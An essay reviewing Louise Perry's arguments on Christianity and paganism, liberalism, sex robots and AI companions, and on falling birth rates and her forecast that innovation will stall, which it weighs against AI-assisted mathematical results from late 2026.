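*We Are Repaganizing* (Perry, 2023), an essay in the American religious magazine First Things, gives Perry's fullest account of what she thinks the West is losing. It begins with the skeletons of newborn boys that archaeologists find at the sites of Roman brothels, whose keepers raised girls for prostitution and had no use for boys.

Perry argues that most cultures admire strength and assume that the weak deserve their place. Christianity taught that God had chosen the weak to shame the strong. Once people believed that, they could see the rape of a slave as a wrong done to the woman herself, not only as an offence against a man with a claim on her. Christians also demanded chastity of men, which Romans had thought unhealthy. Perry concludes that feminism descends from Christianity.

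She then turns this against feminists who support abortion. A foetus is weaker than any woman, so she thinks that anyone who puts the protection of the weak first must oppose killing it. If people give up Christianity, she expects them to return to something like Roman morality, because she thinks paganism is the human default and never quite disappeared. By paganism she means a religious outlook that finds the sacred within this world, rather than the worship of Roman gods. The signs she sees of its return include assisted dying in Canada and the philosopher Peter Singer's view that the law should permit the killing of some newborn babies.

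Perry's argument is weakest on abortion. Someone can want to protect the weak and still deny that an early foetus, which cannot yet feel anything, is one of the people who need protection. Perry replies that any line after conception can be moved, as Singer moves it past birth. But lawmakers often draw lines on a gradual scale, and Britain has allowed abortion since the 1960s without legalising infanticide. Her historical argument does not settle the matter either, because even if Christians were the first to teach that slaves and emperors have equal worth, people who no longer believe in God may have other good reasons to keep believing it.

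Despite her argument, Perry did not want abortion criminalised. She called herself "uneasily agnostic" on it and admitted that in a few circumstances she would want one herself. Madeleine Kearns, in National Review, described the essay as a non-Christian's argument for Christian ethics. *Dark Enchantment*, a later First Things review of a book by John Daniel Davidson, used Perry's definition of paganism and added that pagans end up worshipping power above all else. Davidson was the guest on Perry's March 2026 episode about paganism. He went much further than she had in 2023, telling her that paganism was not fake but evil.

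### Her turn to Christianity

In the essay, Perry wrote of Christianity, "I don't believe, not really." She has since become a Christian. In September 2025 she told the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, that if the religion were supernaturally true, "you would expect it to be sociologically true". She said she had found that it was, especially in its teaching on monogamous marriage, and that this did much to persuade her. She also said she now puts her arguments in theological terms more readily.

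An unbeliever can explain the same facts by pointing out that a religion whose rules produced stable families would tend to last and spread whether or not its God existed. Its social success is therefore only weak evidence that it is true. The case in her 2022 book is unaffected, because she built it on secular premises. But she can no longer give the reason she gave in 2023 for her position on abortion law, which was that, as an unbeliever, she had no religious framework binding her.

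### Harry Potter and liberalism

Perry made a similar argument about liberalism in a New York Times guest essay in January 2026, "The Harry Potter Generation Needs to Grow Up". A Mumsnet user copied out long passages under the same title (MsAmerica, 2026). Perry asks why millennials love the Harry Potter books so much more than younger people do. She thinks J. K. Rowling's books reflect the liberalism of the 1990s, when it seemed possible to keep the best of the old order and gently add the new. She argues that young people who have grown up with economic decline, polarisation and identity politics no longer believe in that world.

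Perry writes that "liberalism is not the human default." She thinks it lasts only in societies that are at once peaceful, rich and trusting, and that people may quickly abandon free speech and democratic habits when those conditions fail. In 2023 she described Christian morality in much the same way, as a clearing that the forest will take back if nobody tends it.

Harry Potter is weak evidence for such a large claim. Perry concedes that the books still sell well and that millennials had the advantage of growing up as they came out. She also cites research in which Potter fans were more tolerant and less authoritarian than other people, but tolerant children may have liked the books more. Surveying different generations at the same age about free speech or political violence would be a much better test.

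Tyler Johnson, a cancer doctor who read all seven books aloud to his sons twice, replied in Wayfare's *Harry Potter in 2026* (2026). He conceded many of Perry's observations but denied that Rowling presents the victory of good as inevitable. Harry and his friends keep going without knowing how the story will end, and Johnson thinks readers need that kind of resolve now. His reply defends the novels well but does not address Perry's claim about the conditions that liberal societies need. She could accept everything he says about perseverance and still hold that claim.

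In June 2026 the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed her on his podcast, *Interesting Times*. The newspaper titled the conversation "Is It Time for a New Sexual Revolution?" and promoted the video version as an explanation of "tradwives", women who promote a traditional housewife's life online. Four years after the book, a large American audience still wanted to hear from her about sex and marriage. Douthat had already been a guest on her show twice.

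### Criticism of her guests and her politics

Transgender Map names about 35 of Perry's guests as "anti-trans figures". The label covers very different people, from the campaigner Kellie-Jay Keen to Hannah Barnes, a journalist who investigated the Tavistock clinic's gender service for children. The site's list of episodes supports a fairer complaint. Between April 2024 and November 2025 Perry staged four debates between pairs of guests, on feminism, masculinity, abortion and eugenics, but none on trans rights, although she repeatedly interviewed critics of trans activism.

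Kaja Kröger criticises Perry and Mary Harrington from the left in *Reactionary Feminists Offer Bad Solutions to Real Problems* (2026), which she wrote for Jacobin in November. She accuses them of aligning themselves with the post-liberal right while trying to look ideologically ambivalent. Post-liberals think that liberalism has put individual freedom too far above family, religion and nation. Kröger also objects to the two women's "biological fatalism" about gender, but she agrees with them that feminists need some sexual morality beyond consent, and that for most people far more is at stake in sex than in going for a walk together.

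Perry's associations give the charge some support. She spoke at the first conference of the conservative Alliance for Responsible Citizenship in 2023, and many of her political guests come from the right. But she has also interviewed Thomas Chatterton Williams about the "woke right", and in March 2026 she and Harrington discussed the disappointments of post-liberalism. She does not seem to have answered Jacobin, whose article is only a month old. She comes closest in the Harry Potter essay, where, as Johnson notes, she says she supports the liberal values whose future she doubts.

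## How technology and AI entered her commentary

Perry has explained sexual culture partly through technology since her first book, which covered the Pill and online pornography. On her podcast she moved on to sex robots, chatbots, smartphones and embryo screening, mostly by interviewing people who had studied or sold them. Her own writing on technology is mainly about falling birth rates, and in one essay on that subject she predicted that innovation would soon stall.

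### Sex robots

In her podcast's sixth episode, which MyPodcastData dates to 19 March 2023, Perry and Diana Fleischman discussed how sex robots would affect the dating market.

They could affect it in two opposite ways. If robots satisfied some of the men who want casual sex, women might face less pressure to provide it. But some men might also stop trying to find a wife, leaving women who want marriage with fewer candidates. Much depends on who buys the robots. Two weeks after the episode, Fortune (2023) published a summary of early research that found people willing to use sex robots differed little from everyone else. Their willingness had no significant link with loneliness, and they seemed mainly to want new sexual experiences. If that holds, robots would compete with casual sex more than with marriage. However, few people have encountered a sex robot, and what people say now may not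 predict what they would do if the robots became cheap and good.

In November 2024 Perry interviewed the anthropologist Roanne van Voorst about a sex robot brothel and virtual partners. Van Voorst had tried several such things for a book, which Nina Power, who often appears on Perry's bonus episodes, reviewed for The Critic in *Love in a remotely-controlled climate* (2024). At the brothel van Voorst ended up talking to Nick, a male doll with screws through his hands who kept falling over. She found her artificial encounters "docile, predictable, controllable" and decided that no machine could replace the surprises of dealing with another person.

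Power went further, complaining that van Voorst took it for granted that people should express such desires. She thought we might reasonably judge a society that approves of sex robots. Perry does not seem to have published her own verdict. Van Voorst's evidence is becoming dated, because Nick most lacked conversation, and chatbots now provide that without a body.

### Chatbots and AI companions

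An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend or romantic partner. RealClearReligion's *AI Romance Is Perverse* (2026) cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which one in five high school students said they or their friends had used a bot for a romantic relationship. Several students may have been referring to the same friend, so the share who have done it themselves is probably much lower.

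According to Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026), a Japanese woman named Yurina Noguchi held a symbolic wedding in late 2025 with Klaus, an AI version of a video game character, who appeared on her phone at the altar. Her wedding planner said he arranged at least one ceremony a month with a virtual character. Japanese law does not recognise these ceremonies.

Perry addressed technology and AI most directly in a bonus episode called "AI Psychosis", which Play Podcasts dates to 10 September 2025. She and Katherine Dee, a technology reporter and internet historian, discussed a New York Times article about people who had developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT. They compared these cases with outbreaks of mental illness that followed earlier communication technologies. Perry's notes refer to "psychosis induced by ChatGPT", but a handful of cases in a newspaper cannot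 establish that the chatbot was the cause, because someone who is already becoming psychotic may start spending hours with a chatbot.

Perry does not appear to have published a developed position on AI companions, AI pornography, AI and work, AI safety or AI regulation, though she may have said more to paying subscribers. Her case against pornography would apply only in part to chatbot romances, which have no performer who could be harmed, but her criticism of companies that profit from compulsive use does apply. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) makes a similar criticism, arguing that companion products turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. The article is theoretical, so it can explain how users might be harmed but cannot show how many are.

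### Smartphones, matchmaking and embryo screening

Perry's interview with the psychologist Jean Twenge on 30 November 2025 was titled "Don't Give Kids Smartphones!" Twenge had just written a book of ten rules for parents who want to keep phones, social media and gaming from taking over their children's lives. On 1 February 2026 Perry talked to Freya India, who writes about girls and works for the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter. India argues that communication technology has taught girls to treat themselves as products, selling their lives on social media, advertising themselves on dating apps and turning themselves into personal brands.

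In her notes on Play Podcasts, Perry wrote that teenagers' wellbeing dropped suddenly in the early 2010s, especially among girls, just as image-based social media such as Instagram arrived. She left it to India to argue that this was no coincidence. The timing alone is weak evidence because much else changed in those years. Researchers would learn more by comparing teenagers whose schools or parents kept them off these apps with similar teenagers who had them.

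*Could A.I. find you a spouse?* (14 December 2025) presented AI more hopefully. Perry wrote that many of her listeners sincerely wanted to marry but could not find anyone, and she called matchmaking "a difficult coordination problem". Her guest, Geoffrey Miller, is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico and chief science adviser to Keeper, a dating service that uses AI to compare people's IQ scores, personality tests, age and social position. Miller believes this matches couples better than intuition does. In September Perry had interviewed Christiana Maxion, a matchmaker who relies on intuition and works for very rich clients in Dubai.

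Miller's job gives him a reason to be optimistic. To test the claim, researchers would need to send similar people to either Keeper or a human matchmaker and count the lasting marriages. Data can rule out some bad matches, such as a man who wants four children and a woman who wants none, but it is much less certain to what extent it can predict whether two people will fall in love. Perry told young women in 2022 to avoid dating apps and meet men through friends. She also asked Miller what part parents and siblings should play.

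Two weeks after the India interview, Perry hosted a debate between Jonathan Anomaly and Emma Waters on whether it is wrong to choose a baby's genes. Anomaly is a philosopher who works for Herasight, a company that sells polygenic embryo screening. Waters, who took a very different view, works on family and biotechnology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Polygenic screening adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's chances of heart disease or diabetes, or its likely height and intelligence. Parents using IVF can then use these estimates to decide which embryo to implant.

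Perry's introduction made the technology sound more powerful than it is. She wrote that it "can give a very full picture" of the future adult. If a score explained 10% of the variation in IQ, a couple who picked the highest-scoring of five healthy embryos would gain about four points on average over picking at random. The gain is small because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do and the score misses most of what affects IQ. She also wrote that there are no longer any people with Down's syndrome on the streets of Iceland and Denmark. That cannot be literally true, since people born before routine screening are still alive.

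She did not say in the introduction which side she favoured. The best clue is what she told John Anderson about surrogacy. She objected to even unpaid surrogacy, because it deliberately separates a newborn from the woman who gave birth, for the sake of adults who want "a bespoke genetic child". Embryo screening involves no such separation, so that objection would not settle her view of it, but she might well dislike the wish to order a particular kind of child.

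### Why she thinks modern life lowers fertility

Perry told Anderson that adult independence is "an illusion that's propped up by technology". Without the Pill, she said, a person had only a few years between depending on parents and looking after children. Modern people extend that period and think of it as normal, although almost everyone who lives long enough will need care again. At the time, she was writing a book called *The Case for Having Kids*.

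In her Spectator essay *Modernity is making you sterile*, Perry compared modern life to cassava, a root that contains cyanide unless it is processed. The South Americans who first grew it scraped, grated, washed and boiled it for days without knowing why. The Portuguese took it to the Old World in the 17th century but skipped these steps. The cyanide builds up in the body so slowly that people do not suspect the food. Perry thinks societies that drop old customs can harm themselves in the same way, and that the damage shows in their birth rates.

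She says several features of modern life reduce fertility: cities, affluence, secularism, less distinct roles for men and women, and more time with strangers than with relatives. Progressives encourage all of these, so she calls progressivism a "sterility meme", an idea whose believers have fewer children. She doubts local explanations such as British house prices, because about 97% of the world's population lives in a country where fertility is falling.

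That is a good reason to look for a general cause, but it does not identify one. Countries usually become richer, more urban and better educated at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change matters most. The cassava comparison also leaves out choice, because nobody wanted the cyanide, but many women are glad to have one child or none.

Perry wants to revive some old customs without giving up modern comforts or rights. Her example is lying-in, the 30 to 40 days after a birth when a mother stayed at home and female relatives and neighbours looked after her. She would like women to have both antibiotics and lying-in. Lying-in might well make early motherhood less lonely, but South Korea gives reason to doubt that it would raise birth rates. Most new mothers there still spend time in a postnatal care centre, and the country has the lowest fertility in the world.

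### From fewer births to fewer inventions

*Modernity's Self-Destruct Button*, a longer essay Perry published in First Things in December 2024, takes the argument from birth rates to the end of modern technology. She uses the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable. It has to exceed two because more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

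Her most alarming example is South Korea, with a fertility rate of 0.7. She writes that births there are on track to be 93 to 98% lower in 2100 than in 2024. At a rate of 0.7, each generation is a third the size of the one before (0.7 ÷ 2.1). If mothers give birth at 33 on average, roughly the South Korean average, there are 2.3 generations between 2024 and 2100. The table applies the same calculation to other rates, leaving out migration.

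| Total fertility rate | Babies after one generation, per 100 now | Babies in 2100, per 100 in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 (stable) | 100 | 100 |
| 1.49 (Britain, 2022) | 71 | 45 |
| 0.7 (South Korea) | 33 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 2 |

A constant fertility rate of 0.7 gives a fall of about 92%, close to the lower end of Perry's range. A fall of 98% would require the rate to drop to around 0.4 and stay there. Nobody can know how many children South Koreans not yet born will want in the 2080s, but even a strong recovery in the rate would start from far fewer mothers.

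Perry then argues that falling birth rates will slow invention. She says that once a country's income passes about $5,000 a head, it starts moving towards a fertility rate below replacement. That leaves it with fewer young people, and scientists and inventors tend to do their best work before their early forties. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who told her that innovation happens "roughly in proportion to economic activity", and that population matters a lot for production. Meanwhile, the old outnumber the young and vote to protect their pensions. Perry therefore expects a gifted child of today to spend her working life keeping hospitals and power stations going, without the money or freedom to invent anything.

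Perry concludes from this that "technological innovation is likely to stall, and soon." She does not expect Elon Musk to colonise Mars. She thinks the slowdown has already begun, and borrows an example from the investor Peter Thiel. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at 977 kilometres an hour, while the latest 737 cruises at 839. Speed is a poor measure here, since airlines have preferred planes that burn less fuel.

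Her premise about population has a further weakness. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when Britain was industrialising. There are more than eight billion now, and far more of them are educated. The world could lose half its people and still have many more potential inventors than it had in Michael Faraday's day. The economist Dean Spears, a guest in February 2026, foresees a decline that might eventually take the population below its 1800 level. That would restore the force of Perry's argument, but it would take much longer than "soon" implies.

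She also had to address the possibility that machines would do the inventing. Futurists use "singularity" for the point at which AI becomes so capable that humans can no longer control technological growth. Perry cites the scientist Vaclav Smil, who doubts warnings of a coming singularity and says it already happened, in the Industrial Revolution. She uses him to suggest that the great break in human history is behind us. But farming had changed human life thousands of years before the steam engine did, so one great break does not rule out another. This brief passage is the nearest she comes in the essay to a view on the risks of advanced AI.

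### The forecast after two years

Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

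In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson described a computer science result from that week. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. The problem had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

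In mathematics and computing, innovation has not stalled in the two years since Perry's forecast. These results also weaken her reasoning. She assumed that new ideas need a large supply of brilliant young people, but here an AI produced many of the ideas while a few people guided or checked it. Hanson's rule could still be right, but economic activity would no longer depend so closely on the number of births. However, the AI industry still needs people to build chips and power stations, and a shrinking country might struggle to find them.

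Perry could fairly reply that proving a theorem does not make aeroplanes faster, and that nobody has yet colonised Mars. Thiel's complaint was that progress on screens hides a lack of progress elsewhere. In March 2026 Perry also interviewed an optimist, Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could recover through a programme of innovation that he calls "Anglofuturism".

A proof does not affect the demographic part of her argument, because it does not raise the birth rate. But AI might change how much a shortage of workers matters. At South Korea's birth rate, and without immigration, the workforce would eventually shrink by two-thirds every 33 years. Output per worker would then have to grow by about 3.3% a year just to keep the economy the same size. At Britain's birth rate, the figure is only about 1%. Perry expects the British state pension to collapse before she reaches 68. That now looks less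 certain than she made it sound, though governments would still have to tax the gains from AI and find people, or machines, to wash and feed the very old.

Her most distant prediction is that very religious groups with large families will inherit the future, and that their world will be "static, parochial, low-tech". She says the Amish, whose fertility is at least as high as early 19th-century Britain's, "could soon come to dominate America". At the British peak of 5.56 children per woman, each generation would be about 2.6 times the size of the last, and today's roughly 400,000 Amish would need nearly seven generations, or around 180 years, to reach 300 million. Almost all the children in each generation would have to stay Amish, and Perry concedes that more of them may leave.
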